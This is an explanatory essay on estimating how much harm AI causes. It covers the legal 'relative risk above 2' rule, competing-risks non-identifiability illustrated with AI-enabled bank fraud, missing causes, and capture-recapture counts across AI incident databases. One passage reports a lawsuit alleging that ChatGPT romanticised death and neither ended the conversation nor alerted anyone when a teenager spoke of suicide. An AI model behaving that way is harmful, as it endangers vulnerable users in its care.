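Civil courts in the United States generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The excess fraction exceeds 50 per cent when the rate ratio exceeds 2, and some courts have used a ratio of 2 as a threshold. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's collection of rulings, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), which concerned people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The federal court held that a relative risk above 2 was enough to meet the plaintiff's burden of proof.

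Accepting a claim when the ratio is above 2 is safe if the ratio is sound and the plaintiff resembles the people in the study, because the true probability of causation may be higher than the excess fraction but not lower. Rejecting a claim merely because the ratio is below 2 is a mistake. With a ratio of 1.5, for example, the probability could be 33 per cent or 90 per cent. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, explains that when the ratio is below 2, the epidemiological evidence alone does not show whether causation is more likely than not.

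The cases that the excess fraction leaves out also matter in law. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise not have happened or would have happened later. A chatbot would meet that definition if someone who died in March would have lived until October without it.

Such questions may soon arise in the suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026 and five private suits from the same week. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They cite suicides, violence and delusions as examples of harm, but may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death to show that the company misled the public.

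Families who sue over a death must prove causation. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing 33 coordinated suits. In one, the father of fifteen-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when the boy spoke of suicide. OpenAI has argued in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability.

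In November 2025, the company answered an earlier suit over the death of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, pointed to suicidal thoughts he had reported having for years before he used it, and blamed his misuse of the product.

In Rothman's model, earlier suicidal thoughts are a component cause, and the chatbot may be another component of the same causal pie, just as an old head injury and an icy path can together cause a fall. Proof that a user was already vulnerable therefore doesn't exonerate the chatbot. His vulnerability may even explain why the conversations affected him when millions of other users came to no harm. Such a defence would have to show that his illness and circumstances would have led to his death at about the same time without the chatbot.

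If the illness and the chatbot would each have been enough to cause the death, neither passes a but-for test. California courts, where the coordinated cases are pending, can instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A jury could then hold OpenAI responsible for a death that researchers comparing rates would count as background.

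## Asking what would happen if the AI cause were removed

The bank's figure of 200 preventable losses depended on the assumption that a criminal without a cloned voice would have given up. He might instead have sent the same customer a forged invoice and taken the money a month later. Even a correctly labelled count therefore does not show how many victims would have escaped harm without AI.

### Two dates for every customer

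One approach uses the hidden, or latent, failure times that Prentice and colleagues criticised, one for each kind of fraud. X is the date a customer would lose money to AI-enabled fraud if there were no other kind, and Y is the date the customer would lose money to other fraud if there were no AI-enabled kind. Either date may be decades away or may never come. The bank observes only the earlier of the two dates and its cause.

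T = min(X, Y)

If a customer loses money to a cloned voice in March, X is in March and Y is some unknown later date.

The net risk of other fraud by time t is P(Y ≤ t), the share of customers who would have lost money by then in a world without AI-enabled fraud. The cumulative incidence of other fraud, 0.8 per cent at the bank, instead leaves out customers who lost money to AI-enabled fraud first. Subtracting the net risk from the 1 per cent of customers who actually lost money gives the share whom removing AI-enabled fraud would have protected.

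*Unobservable Quantities in Competing Risks*, a Harvard blog post, notes that the standard textbook by Kalbfleisch and Prentice confines this interpretation to a supplementary section. But the dates make it possible to state exactly what cannot be determined from the bank's records.

### Why the records fit more than one answer

If the same people tend to fall for both kinds of fraud, the dates X and Y are dependent, and a customer who escaped the AI fraud might soon have lost money anyway. If the dates are independent, a victim of a cloned voice was no more likely than anyone else to lose money to a forged invoice. The bank's data cannot show which is true. David Cox pointed this out in 1959 for two causes, and Tsiatis (1975) proved it for any number of causes in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*.

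The proof for two causes is short. Let h₁(t) and h₂(t) be the cause-specific rates of AI-enabled and other fraud, and S(t) the share of customers still free of any loss. The bank can estimate all three, however X and Y are related. Now invent a second population whose dates X* and Y* are independent, with

P(X* > t) = exp(−H₁(t)) and P(Y* > t) = exp(−H₂(t))

where H₁(t) and H₂(t) are the two rates added up (integrated) from the start to time t. Because the invented dates are independent, the chance that both fall after t is the product, exp(−H₁(t) − H₂(t)). This equals S(t), since the two rates together make up the total rate of loss. The chance of a first loss from AI in a short interval Δ after t is then h₁(t) × S(t) × Δ, exactly as at the real bank, and the same holds for other fraud. The invented population therefore produces the same losses, at the same times and with the same labels,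 as the real one. More customers or more exact dates would not help, because the two populations match in every quantity that the bank could measure.

Tsiatis therefore warned that a good fit to the observed deaths is no evidence of independence, because an independent model can always be made to fit. Researchers had often assumed independence and then taken a good fit as support for the assumption.

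His own example concerns laboratory animals exposed to two diseases. The chance that an animal's two latent dates of death fall after ages s and t is

P(X > s, Y > t) = exp(−0.1s − 0.2t − δst)

where δ sets the strength of the dependence. When δ is positive, animals that would hold out longest against one disease tend to succumb early to the other. The true chance of surviving the first disease alone to age t is exp(−0.1t), whatever the value of δ. At age 10, in arbitrary units, that is 37 per cent. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would calculate exp(−0.1t − δt²/2) instead. With δ at 0.02 the answer is 13.5 per cent, and with δ at 0.1 it is 0.25 per cent. The analyst would have made no error in the arithmetic and would have had perfect data.

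The bank's own counts leave the same room. Suppose that fraud can reach only some customers, perhaps those on a list that criminals trade, and that the two kinds of fraud strike independently within that group. The bank does not know who is on the list. Across all its customers X and Y are then dependent, because anyone who falls victim to one kind must be on the list and is therefore exposed to the other. Each row below reproduces the bank's 50 and 150 AI-enabled losses and its 450 and 350 other losses:

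| Customers whom fraud can reach | Other losses in the year without AI | Losses prevented by removing AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 801 | 199 |
| 2,000 | 838 | 162 |
| 1,100 | 918 | 82 |

In the top row, the 200 people who lost money to AI would otherwise have faced the same small risk as everyone else for the rest of the year, so on average fewer than one of them would have lost money another way. In the bottom row, 1,000 of the 1,100 people within reach lose money during the year, and most of those who escaped an AI-caused loss would have lost money another way by December.

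According to *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model* (2022), Wang showed in 2014 that two dependent models with different strengths of dependence can also fit the same data. *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* (Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom, 2012) cites Crowder's 1991 result that even an analyst who knew the separate distributions of X and Y could not work out how the two dates are related. Crowder called this an "identifiability crisis".

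### Bounds on the number of losses prevented

The records do rule some answers out. In 1976 Arthur Peterson, later a co-author of Prentice's, published limits that hold whatever the dependence. Lindqvist (2006), in *Competing Risks*, gives them in a form that fits the bank directly. With F₁ and F₂ as the cumulative incidences of AI-enabled and other fraud:

F₂(t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) ≤ F₁(t) + F₂(t)

One can check this by grouping the customers by outcome. The 800 who lost money to other fraud would have lost it without AI too. The 99,000 who lost nothing would still have lost nothing, because neither of their dates fell within the year. The only unknown is how many of the 200 victims of AI-enabled fraud would have lost money another way. Without AI, between 0.8 per cent (if none would have) and 1.0 per cent (if all would have) of customers would have had a loss. Removing AI would therefore prevent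 between 0 and 200 losses.

The estimate that 0.8 to 1.0 per cent of customers would still lose money without AI is quite precise, but the corresponding estimate of the losses AI added, 0 to 200, includes every plausible answer. The width of the range always equals the number of AI-enabled losses, so it grows as AI becomes more important. If 900 of the 1,000 losses were AI-enabled, between 0.1 and 1.0 per cent of customers would still lose money without AI. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026) describes such bounds as wide and uninformative.

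Data from several dates can rule out slightly more than Peterson's limits do. Suppose a consultant claims that, without AI, other fraud would have reached 480 customers by June and 810 by December. Both numbers are within Peterson's limits of 450 to 500 for June and 800 to 1,000 for December. But the claim implies that 30 of AI's victims would have lost money another way by June and only 10 by December, which is impossible because a cumulative count cannot fall. Crowder identified this extra condition, and *A characterization of marginal distributions of (possibly dependent) lifetime variables* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1997) showed that, apart from a technical requirement, nothing else can be ruled out.

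If the two causes are independent, removing AI would prevent about 199 losses, very close to the upper limit. If they are not, the true number could be at most one higher but as many as 199 lower. Bedford and Meilijson give a related example in which both observed rates are constant and the latent date for one cause also follows a constant rate. This latent rate must be at least as high as the observed rate for that cause, and assuming independence gives the lowest value allowed. For the bank, this would mean that assuming independence gives the largest possible estimate of the benefit of removing AI. Criminals of both kinds look for people who have savings and answer the phone, so the true number is probably lower than 199, though the records do not show by how much.

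The limits also depend on how accurate the labels are. With the error rates used earlier, the bank's 200 AI labels would correspond to about 231 true cases, and the range would run from 0 to 231.

### When criminals change methods

Peterson's limits assume that removing AI would leave Y as it was. The 800 ordinary losses would still happen, and the 99,000 customers who lost nothing would still lose nothing. That is a reasonable starting point for two diseases, since curing heart disease does not itself cause cancer. It is less reasonable for fraud, because a criminal who can no longer clone voices may well look for new victims.

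The limits still hold if he returns to the same customer with a forged invoice, because that customer is one of the 200. But they can fail if he targets someone else. A gang might make less from each forged invoice than from each cloned voice, and so target more people. If it defrauded 250 customers who would otherwise have lost nothing, the bank would have 1,050 victims instead of 1,000, so removing AI would have added 50.

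The limits can also fail in the other direction. Profits from cloned-voice fraud may pay for a call centre that also carries out ordinary telephone fraud. If 40 of the 800 ordinary losses depended on that money, removing AI could prevent 240 losses, more than the number labelled as AI.

One possible explanation for the rise in the bank's AI-enabled losses is that criminals switched methods. If they had moved 100 frauds from old methods to cloned voices, and would move them back if AI were removed, its removal would prevent at most the other 100 of the 200 AI-enabled frauds.

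### Evidence that narrows the range

Unlike death, fraud can happen to the same person twice, which helps researchers. Rodríguez (2005), in lecture notes on competing risks, points out that the problem disappears when researchers can observe more than one of the latent dates. His example is a long-running survey in which people may drop out or die. Researchers who trace the dropouts can learn when they died and see whether dropping out and dying are related.

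The bank can do something similar by continuing to observe customers after their first loss. Fifty customers lost money to AI-enabled fraud in the first half-year. If all 100,000 customers face the same risk, probably none of the 50 would lose money to other fraud in the second half. If fraud can reach only 2,000 people, about 12 of the 50 would, and if it can reach only 1,100, about 36 would. The bank could therefore distinguish between the rows of the table above by adding a column for second losses to its records.

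The comparison is imperfect because the first loss may change what follows. A victim may become more careful, or the bank may lock the account. Either would reduce second losses and make the two kinds of fraud look more independent than they are. Criminals may also sell the names of people who have paid once, which would have the opposite effect. After a death by suicide, there is no second event to observe.

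Another approach is to measure the risk factors that the two kinds of victims share. In a post for Statistical Horizons, the sociologist Paul Allison simulated 10,000 people at risk of two events. One characteristic affected only the first event, with a true effect of 0.5, and another affected only the second. When nothing else linked the events, the standard analysis estimated the first effect at 0.49. When Allison added a hidden factor that raised both risks, the estimate fell to 0.35, and the second characteristic falsely appeared to affect the first event. His remedy is to include shared risk factors in the analysis. For the bank, these might be age, savings and earlier losses. Among customers who are alike in all of these, it is more plausible that the two risks are independent, though no test can show that the list is complete.

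An analyst can also assume a particular dependence between X and Y and calculate the net risks. The usual tool is a copula, a function that combines the separate probabilities for X and Y into a joint probability. If the dates are independent, the copula is the product of the two probabilities. Zheng and Klein proved in 1995 that the observed data determine both net risks once the copula is known. They also suggested using partial knowledge of the copula to bound those risks. Schwarz and colleagues consider a known copula "quite as unrealistic" as independence. Trying a range of copulas, like the range of list sizes above, can still show how strong the dependence would have to be to change the conclusion.

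Some researchers try to estimate the dependence from the data. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) points out that Tsiatis's proof placed no restriction on the shape of the two distributions, so assuming a particular shape can make an estimate possible. The danger is that different assumptions can fit the same data equally well. In Tsiatis's own example, the rate of death from the first disease is 0.1 + δt, which rises with age. An analyst who assumes his formula will attribute the rise to dependence between the diseases, while one who assumes independence will fit it equally well by treating the first disease as more dangerous with age. Lindqvist notes that δ can be estimated in both models, but it measures dependence in only one of them.

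### Using differences between customers

Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which the result of Cox and Tsiatis no longer holds if the analyst has information about individuals. The argument, set out in the notes *Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, starts with customers who have almost no risk of AI-enabled fraud, perhaps because they never answer the phone. For these customers, other fraud has practically no competing risk, so its observed rate is its net rate. The analyst can work out how X and Y are related by comparing customers with many combinations of the two risks.

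The conditions are demanding. Personal characteristics must act on the rates in a specified way, for instance by multiplying them, and must leave the dependence between X and Y unchanged. The customers must also include people with every combination of the two risks, from almost none to extremely high. At a bank where 99 per cent of customers lose nothing in a year, very few will have extremely high risks.

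A related method uses an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a characteristic affects one cause and not the other. For example, having relatives whose voices are online might raise the risk of a voice-cloning scam without affecting the risk of card theft. Rodríguez objects that nobody can check this assumption and that it could easily be false, since families that post videos may also reveal birthdays and addresses that help ordinary criminals. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) partly answers this objection. For one widely used family of copulas, it derives a test that can show such restrictions to be incompatible with the data. Passing the test does not prove a restriction true. A restriction may also fail only because the chosen copula was wrong, so the paper recommends trying several.

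Other recent work reaches firmer conclusions about narrower questions. Shih and colleagues leave both distributions and the copula unspecified. They assume only that two characteristics affect one cause and not the other, which lets them identify the ratio of the two effects. The bank might learn that an extra ten years of age raises the risk of ordinary fraud twice as much as an extra €10,000 in savings does, but not how many customers would lose money without AI. Shih and colleagues also describe work by Willems and others (2025) that bounds an effect, often narrowly enough to show whether it is positive or negative.

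### Removing AI by a stated means

All these methods are meant to estimate Y, the date of a loss in a world without AI-enabled fraud, but Y depends on how the fraud is removed. Prentice and colleagues argued in 1978 that the question of what happens when a cause disappears is "not well posed" until someone specifies how it disappears. If a telephone company blocked cloned voices, the criminals would still have their lists and their staff. If the police arrested the gangs, their ordinary frauds would stop as well. If nobody had invented voice cloning, some of the gangs would never have formed. Each case would leave a different number of losses. Prentice and colleagues thought researchers could sometimes extrapolate sensibly once the mechanism was specified.

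*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) builds this requirement into its definitions. It describes the net risk as the risk "under elimination of competing events" and cumulative incidence as the risk without eliminating them. Comparing two treatments by net risk gives a direct effect, meaning the treatment's effect on one event if the competing event never happened. Comparing them by cumulative incidence gives the total effect, which includes any change that occurs because the treatment makes the competing event more or less common.

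They illustrate the difference with a trial of estrogen therapy in men with prostate cancer:

| | Estrogen (125 men) | Placebo (127 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from prostate cancer | 26 | 35 |
| Deaths from other causes | 63 | 54 |
| All deaths | 89 | 89 |

Fewer men on estrogen died of prostate cancer. The drug may have slowed the cancer, or it may have killed some men in other ways before the cancer could. In an extreme case, a drug that immediately killed every patient by heart failure would reduce cancer deaths to zero. The direct effect would distinguish these explanations, but it is defined for a world in which people can die only of prostate cancer, which doctors cannot create. To estimate it, researchers would also need to measure every important factor that affects both kinds of death. They would need to do this even in a randomized trial, because they can randomize who gets the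 drug but cannot randomize who dies of other causes.

Stensrud and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (2019). They imagine splitting the treatment into two components, one that acts on the cancer and one that acts on the other causes of death, and ask what each would do on its own. As *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) explains, the two effects on cancer deaths add up to the total effect. This approach doesn't require imagining a world without death from heart disease. But researchers must be able to say what the components are, and even in a perfect trial they have to adjust for common causes of cancer death and death from other causes.

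The approach suits a bank that introduces a voice detector and a one-day hold on large payments at the same time, because the two measures are separate and the bank could later test one without the other. The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot whose warmth both comforts a lonely user and keeps him from calling a friend.

To find out how much harm AI adds, the bank can compare total losses, whatever their label, with and without a specified measure against AI. It does not need to separate the causes. The total answers the bank's question if it wants to know how many customers would have kept their money, although Young and colleagues warn that combining all outcomes often fails to answer a medical question. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug slows cancer, for example, learns little from deaths of every kind. If the bank assigns the measure at random and keeps track of everyone,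 the comparison needs neither latent dates nor a copula, and wrong labels do not affect it.

Suppose the bank gives software that blocks every cloned voice to a random half of its 100,000 customers. The unprotected half should have about 500 losses in a year. The protected half should have about 400 if the criminals give up, and about 500 if they reach every victim another way. Chance alone could move the difference by about 60 in either direction, so one year of data would distinguish between these extremes but would give only a rough estimate if the true effect were somewhere in between.

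Displacement can distort even this trial. If criminals who fail with protected customers move on to 50 unprotected ones, the bank will see 400 losses in the protected half and 550 in the other. The software will appear to have prevented 150 losses, but the bank's total will have fallen by only 50. Assigning the software to whole regions would reduce the distortion if most gangs work within one region, but it would leave fewer independent comparisons.

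Researchers who cannot run a trial may be able to use staggered releases. If a voice-cloning tool works in Portuguese a year before it works in Danish, they can compare how total fraud changes in the two language areas during that year. Because the comparison uses total fraud, it accounts for criminals switching methods within each area, and no one has to decide which frauds involved AI. The comparison is valid only if fraud would have followed similar trends in both areas without the tool. It measures the effect of introducing the tool, which may differ from the effect of withdrawing it later, when gangs have already hired staff and learned which customers pay.

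## Correcting for unrecorded events and missing causes

So far we have assumed that the bank knows about all 1,000 losses and how each one happened, but real records are less complete. Some customers are too embarrassed to report a fraud, so their losses are never recorded. Others report it, but nobody finds out how the criminal did it, so the bank records the loss without a cause. AI incident databases can also list the same event several times, or have a single entry for something that happened to thousands of people.

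A missing cause is the easiest of these gaps to correct because the bank knows how many of its losses have no recorded cause.

### Losses without a known cause

Suppose investigators establish the method for 600 of the 1,000 losses and find that 120 of them involved AI. If AI is as common among the 400 unexplained losses as among the explained ones, the total is:

120 + 400 × (120 ÷ 600) = 200

Without that assumption, the true number could be anywhere from 120, if none of the 400 involved AI, to 520, if all of them did.

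Dropping the 400 losses with no recorded cause amounts to assuming that none were AI-enabled. It leaves 120 AI-enabled losses among 100,000 customers, a cumulative incidence of 0.12 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. Recording the 400 as "other" gives the same figure and misclassifies any that were AI-enabled.

Statisticians describe causes as "missing at random" if the chance of recording a cause depends only on facts that are known for every event, and not on the cause itself. With K as the cause and W as the known facts, such as the date and the amount:

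P(cause recorded | K, W) = P(cause recorded | W)

Despite the name, the chance that investigators explain a loss can differ from one loss to another. Suppose they had instead explained 400 of the 500 losses in the first half-year, 40 of them AI-enabled, and only 200 of the 500 in the second, 60 of them AI-enabled. Pooling the year gives 100 AI-enabled losses out of 600 explained, which suggests 167 in all 1,000. Treating each half-year separately gives 10 per cent of 500 plus 30 per cent of 500, or 200. The pooled estimate is too low because investigators explained fewer losses in the months when AI was more common. The separate estimates are right as long as, within each half-year, investigators were equally likely to explain AI-enabled and other losses.

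A bank that wants to know whether AI-enabled fraud affects older customers more than younger ones needs a method that compares rates between groups. Goetghebeur and Ryan (1995), in *Analysis of Competing Risks Survival Data When Some Failure Types Are Missing*, proposed one that keeps unexplained losses in the analysis. The bank still knows which customer lost money and when, so these losses help estimate the combined rate of AI-enabled and other fraud. To separate the two rates, Goetghebeur and Ryan assume that the baseline rates, those for a reference customer, stay in a fixed ratio over time. If AI-enabled fraud runs at a quarter of the rate of other fraud for such a customer, an unexplained loss has a one in five chance of being AI-enabled. The analysis estimates this ratio and the effects of age together. At the bank, the ratio moved from 1:9 in the first half-year to 3:7 in the second,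 so the analyst would have to let it change over time.

Lu and Tsiatis (2001) fill in the missing causes with random draws in *Multiple Imputation Methods for Estimating Regression Coefficients in the Competing Risks Model with Missing Cause of Failure*. The bank would use the 600 explained losses to fit a formula that predicts the chance of AI involvement from the date, the amount and the customer's age. It would then draw a label at random for each of the 400 unexplained losses, according to the predicted chance, and calculate the rates as if it knew every cause. It would repeat this, say, twenty times and average the results. The margin of error includes the variation between repeats, because a single filled-in dataset would make the results look more certain than they are. This method needs a good prediction formula but not a fixed ratio between the rates.

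With the simple 20 per cent prediction, the bank's total could vary by chance from about 180 to 220. That range is valid only if the causes are missing at random; otherwise, the total could still be anywhere from 120 to 520.

### Why AI involvement goes missing

AI can make the cause of a loss harder to establish. The payment record shows where a stolen card was used, but a convincing email written by software looks like any other email to the victim, and a very good cloned voice may pass for a human impersonator. If AI-caused losses go unexplained more often for this reason, AI caused a larger share of the 400 unexplained losses than of the 600 explained ones, and the estimate of 200 is too low. The bias could also run the other way. Investigators may work harder on a suspected voice clone because the technique is new, and customers who have read about cloned voices may raise the suspicion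 themselves.

Each row of this table produces exactly the bank's records, with 120 AI-enabled losses and 480 others among the 600 explained:

| AI-enabled losses explained | Other losses explained | True number of AI-enabled losses |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57% | 160 |
| 60% | 60% | 200 |
| 43% | 67% | 280 |
| 23% | 100% | 520 |

The bank cannot tell which row is true by analysing the same records further, but it might find out by picking 50 of the 400 unexplained losses at random and investigating them thoroughly, by listening to call recordings and asking telephone companies for their data. If 20 of the 50 turned out to be AI-enabled, the estimate would be 120 + 160 = 280, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 225 to 335. Because the bank would choose the 50 at random, it would no longer have to assume that causes are missing at random. It would, however, have to determine the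 cause of nearly all 50, which may be impossible where nobody kept a recording.

Suicide registers have no equivalent of the 600 explained losses. Chatbot use is usually discovered only when someone has a reason to look for it. Families may call a lawyer or a journalist if they find disturbing messages on a phone, but not if the messages are mundane. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the share of chatbot users among well-investigated deaths applies to all the others. A fairer check would examine the accounts of a random sample of people who died by suicide and a comparable sample of living people.

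### Duplicates and composite entries

The number of entries in an incident database can be far higher or far lower than the number of events. For the study of chatbots and self-harm described earlier, Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's monitor and found that matching entries for the United States rose almost tenfold, from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of one event, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD's four-day limit on adding articles to an event probably contributed to the duplication.

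Composite entries create the opposite error when a count treats each one as a single event. Mengesha and colleagues attributed at least 10,014 harmful conversations to the AIID's entries for 2025, and two composite entries supplied nearly all of them. One was based on OpenAI's statement about its users and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on two outside documents.

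Counting the incidents in another public list took considerable judgement. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source for failures and security flaws involving AI agents and gathered 602 candidates. A curator reviewed each proposed match between candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. The registry preserves every merging decision, so other researchers can check or reverse it.

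Removing duplicates did not make the records equivalent. A campaign that harms many victims still counts as one record. Of the 487 records, 285 came from researchers' demonstrations or from security flaws reported to a company, and only five of those involved actual harm. Of the other 202, which describe attacks and failures in real use, 179 involved actual harm. The overall share with actual harm, 38 per cent, therefore depends mainly on how many demonstrations and reported flaws the registry includes. Kumar and colleagues also warn that duplicate reports cannot be used to determine how many events nobody disclosed or found.

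### Estimating events that are on no list

Ecologists have a method for counting animals they never see. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then catch a second batch and count the tags. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes this method, called capture–recapture, and notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software and of academic articles on a topic. With n₁ and n₂ as the sizes of the two catches, n₁₂ as the number of individuals in both and N as the unknown total:

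n₁ ÷ N ≈ n₁₂ ÷ n₂, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂

In capture-recapture estimation, two incident databases can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one lists 60 events of a certain kind, the other lists 50, and 20 events appear in both. The first database contains 40 per cent of the events in the second. If it also contains 40 per cent of all events, the total is 60 ÷ 0.4, or 150. Together the databases list 90 different events, so 60 would be missing from both.

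Suppose the true number is 200. Independent databases would then share about 15 events, since 60 × 50 ÷ 200 = 15. The five extra shared events lower the estimate from 200 to 150 and the estimated number of missing events from 105 to 60.

News coverage can produce this error. Suppose newspapers report 150 of the 200 events. One database records 40 per cent of the reported events and the other records a third, independently of each other. They will list 60 and 50 events, with about 20 in common, and the formula will give 150, the correct number of events in the newspapers. The other 50 had no chance of entering either database, and adding a third database compiled from the same newspapers would not reveal them. A list with different sources, such as calls to a fraud helpline, might reveal them.

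An analyst can also undercount the overlap. If the analyst misses ten of the 20 shared events because the databases describe them differently, the estimate doubles to 300. If the analyst misses five, the estimate is 200, which is correct only because two errors cancel out.

One can write the dependence between the lists as an odds ratio, θ, which compares the odds that an event is in the second database if it is in the first with the odds if it is not:

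events on neither list = θ × (only on the first × only on the second) ÷ on both

In this example, the number of events missing from both lists is θ × (40 × 30) ÷ 20, or 60θ. If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 150. The true total of 200 requires a θ of about 1.8, and a θ of 3 would give 270. Two lists provide only three counts (40, 30 and 20), which are not enough to estimate both the total and θ, just as the bank's records could not determine how its two kinds of fraud were related.

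Capture–recapture cannot estimate how many events are missing when one database already contains the others' records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) describes a dataset that combines aviation accident records from many countries. The original plan was to compare it with two worldwide compilations and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. But the dataset already included both compilations, so the overlap would have shown only that the same software had read the same files. The paper therefore gives no estimate, and adds that modelling the dependence would not fix the problem. Comparing MIT's incident tracker with the AIID, its only source, would fail for the same reason. Nearly all the incidents would match, so the estimated number of missing incidents would be close to zero.

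### How much the databases overlap

The three largest collections of AI incidents are the AIID, the OECD's monitor and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). Although they are separate projects, they are not independent samples. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes both the AIID and AIAAIC as drawing primarily on news and trade media. Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AIID, write that the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC index similar public reports by different methods. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources.

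Measuring the overlap would require matching the databases event by event. Several research teams have combined them, but the published totals do not supply the number that capture–recapture needs:

| Study | Entries or incidents | Treatment of duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | 9,705 (AIID 1,200; AIAAIC 1,478; OECD 7,027) | Kept |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 (AIID and AIAAIC together 2,872; OECD 6,129) | Merged |
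| Jiao and colleagues, children only | 1,331 (AIID 47; AIAAIC 141; OECD 1,143) | Removed |

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses one news article for each entry, so an incident in all three databases can count three times. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged matching incidents. The difference between their total and the 9,705 does not give the number of duplicates, because they also removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, and the two teams collected their data at different times. Jiao and colleagues also excluded duplicates, but their total does not show how many there were.

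The formula could give misleading estimates for chatbots and self-harm. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases in the AIID and three in the OECD's monitor. If all three were among the six, the formula would give 6 × 3 ÷ 3 = 6, implying that the databases had missed no cases. If only one was, it would give 18. Neither estimate is credible for a country where millions of people talk to chatbots, and the first would be more misleading because of the overlap between the databases.

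### What reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives and pass it to someone who will report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the harms reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 2 in 100 would pass all six. If 80 per cent did, about 26 in 100 would.

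The filters favour sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims, such as a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is unlikely to get through, since each applicant sees only a refusal. Contributors' reading habits also affect what gets recorded. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and most of them told the AIID that they submitted what they happened to read.

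Psychiatric harm is an example of this selection. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed English and French news reports of people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. The searches found 214 articles, of which 71 met the criteria, all published between September 2025 and January 2026. They described 36 cases.

The review's percentages count articles, not people. Its summary gives suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", but there were only 36 cases altogether, and the 61 are articles for which the coders could record an outcome. If one teenager's suicide attracted twelve articles and twelve adults' hospital admissions attracted one each, half the articles would describe a death, although only one of the thirteen people had died. Similarly, 19 of 21 articles about minors reported a fatal outcome, compared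 with 17 of 35 about adults, but this difference may reflect how often newspapers write about the same child's death.

Lawsuits also seem to determine which cases become known. Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A legal complaint gives a journalist named people, a story and often the chat logs. Chat logs were the main evidence in 34 of 61 articles, while police or medical documents were the main evidence in one. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for the crisis, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Readers therefore learn much about what the chatbot wrote, but seldom enough to judge what else might have caused the crisis.

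### What companies disclose

Company filings might provide a list of incidents that does not depend on newspapers. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important risks and events in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 21 such companies to 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. It then searched the reports that each company filed in the twelve months after an incident.

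Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3 per cent, appeared in a filing as specific events. For three others, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or other legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For another 278, the company gave only general warnings about the same technology or kind of harm, and for the remaining 22 it disclosed nothing relevant. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific or legal disclosure and found nothing they had missed.

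The companies had not necessarily broken any rule, because the law requires them to report only what matters to investors. The incidents that did appear tended to involve large costs or legal proceedings. Examples include the property company Zillow, with a reported impact of about $304 million, and General Motors' automated-taxi business Cruise, with about $478 million. One user's death might never affect a large company's accounts enough for the company to report it.

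The 307 incidents are a selected sample, because each had to attract publicity and involve an identifiable company that could be linked to a firm that files these reports in the United States. The search started from the AIID, so it could not count incidents that appeared only in filings, a number that capture–recapture requires. If the companies' filings had described 20 AI incidents in all, including the four matches, the formula would give 307 × 20 ÷ 4, or 1,535. With three matches it would give 2,047 and with five 1,228, so one doubtful match would change the estimate by hundreds. The estimate would probably be too low, since a failure that costs $400 million tends to appear in both newspapers and company filings.

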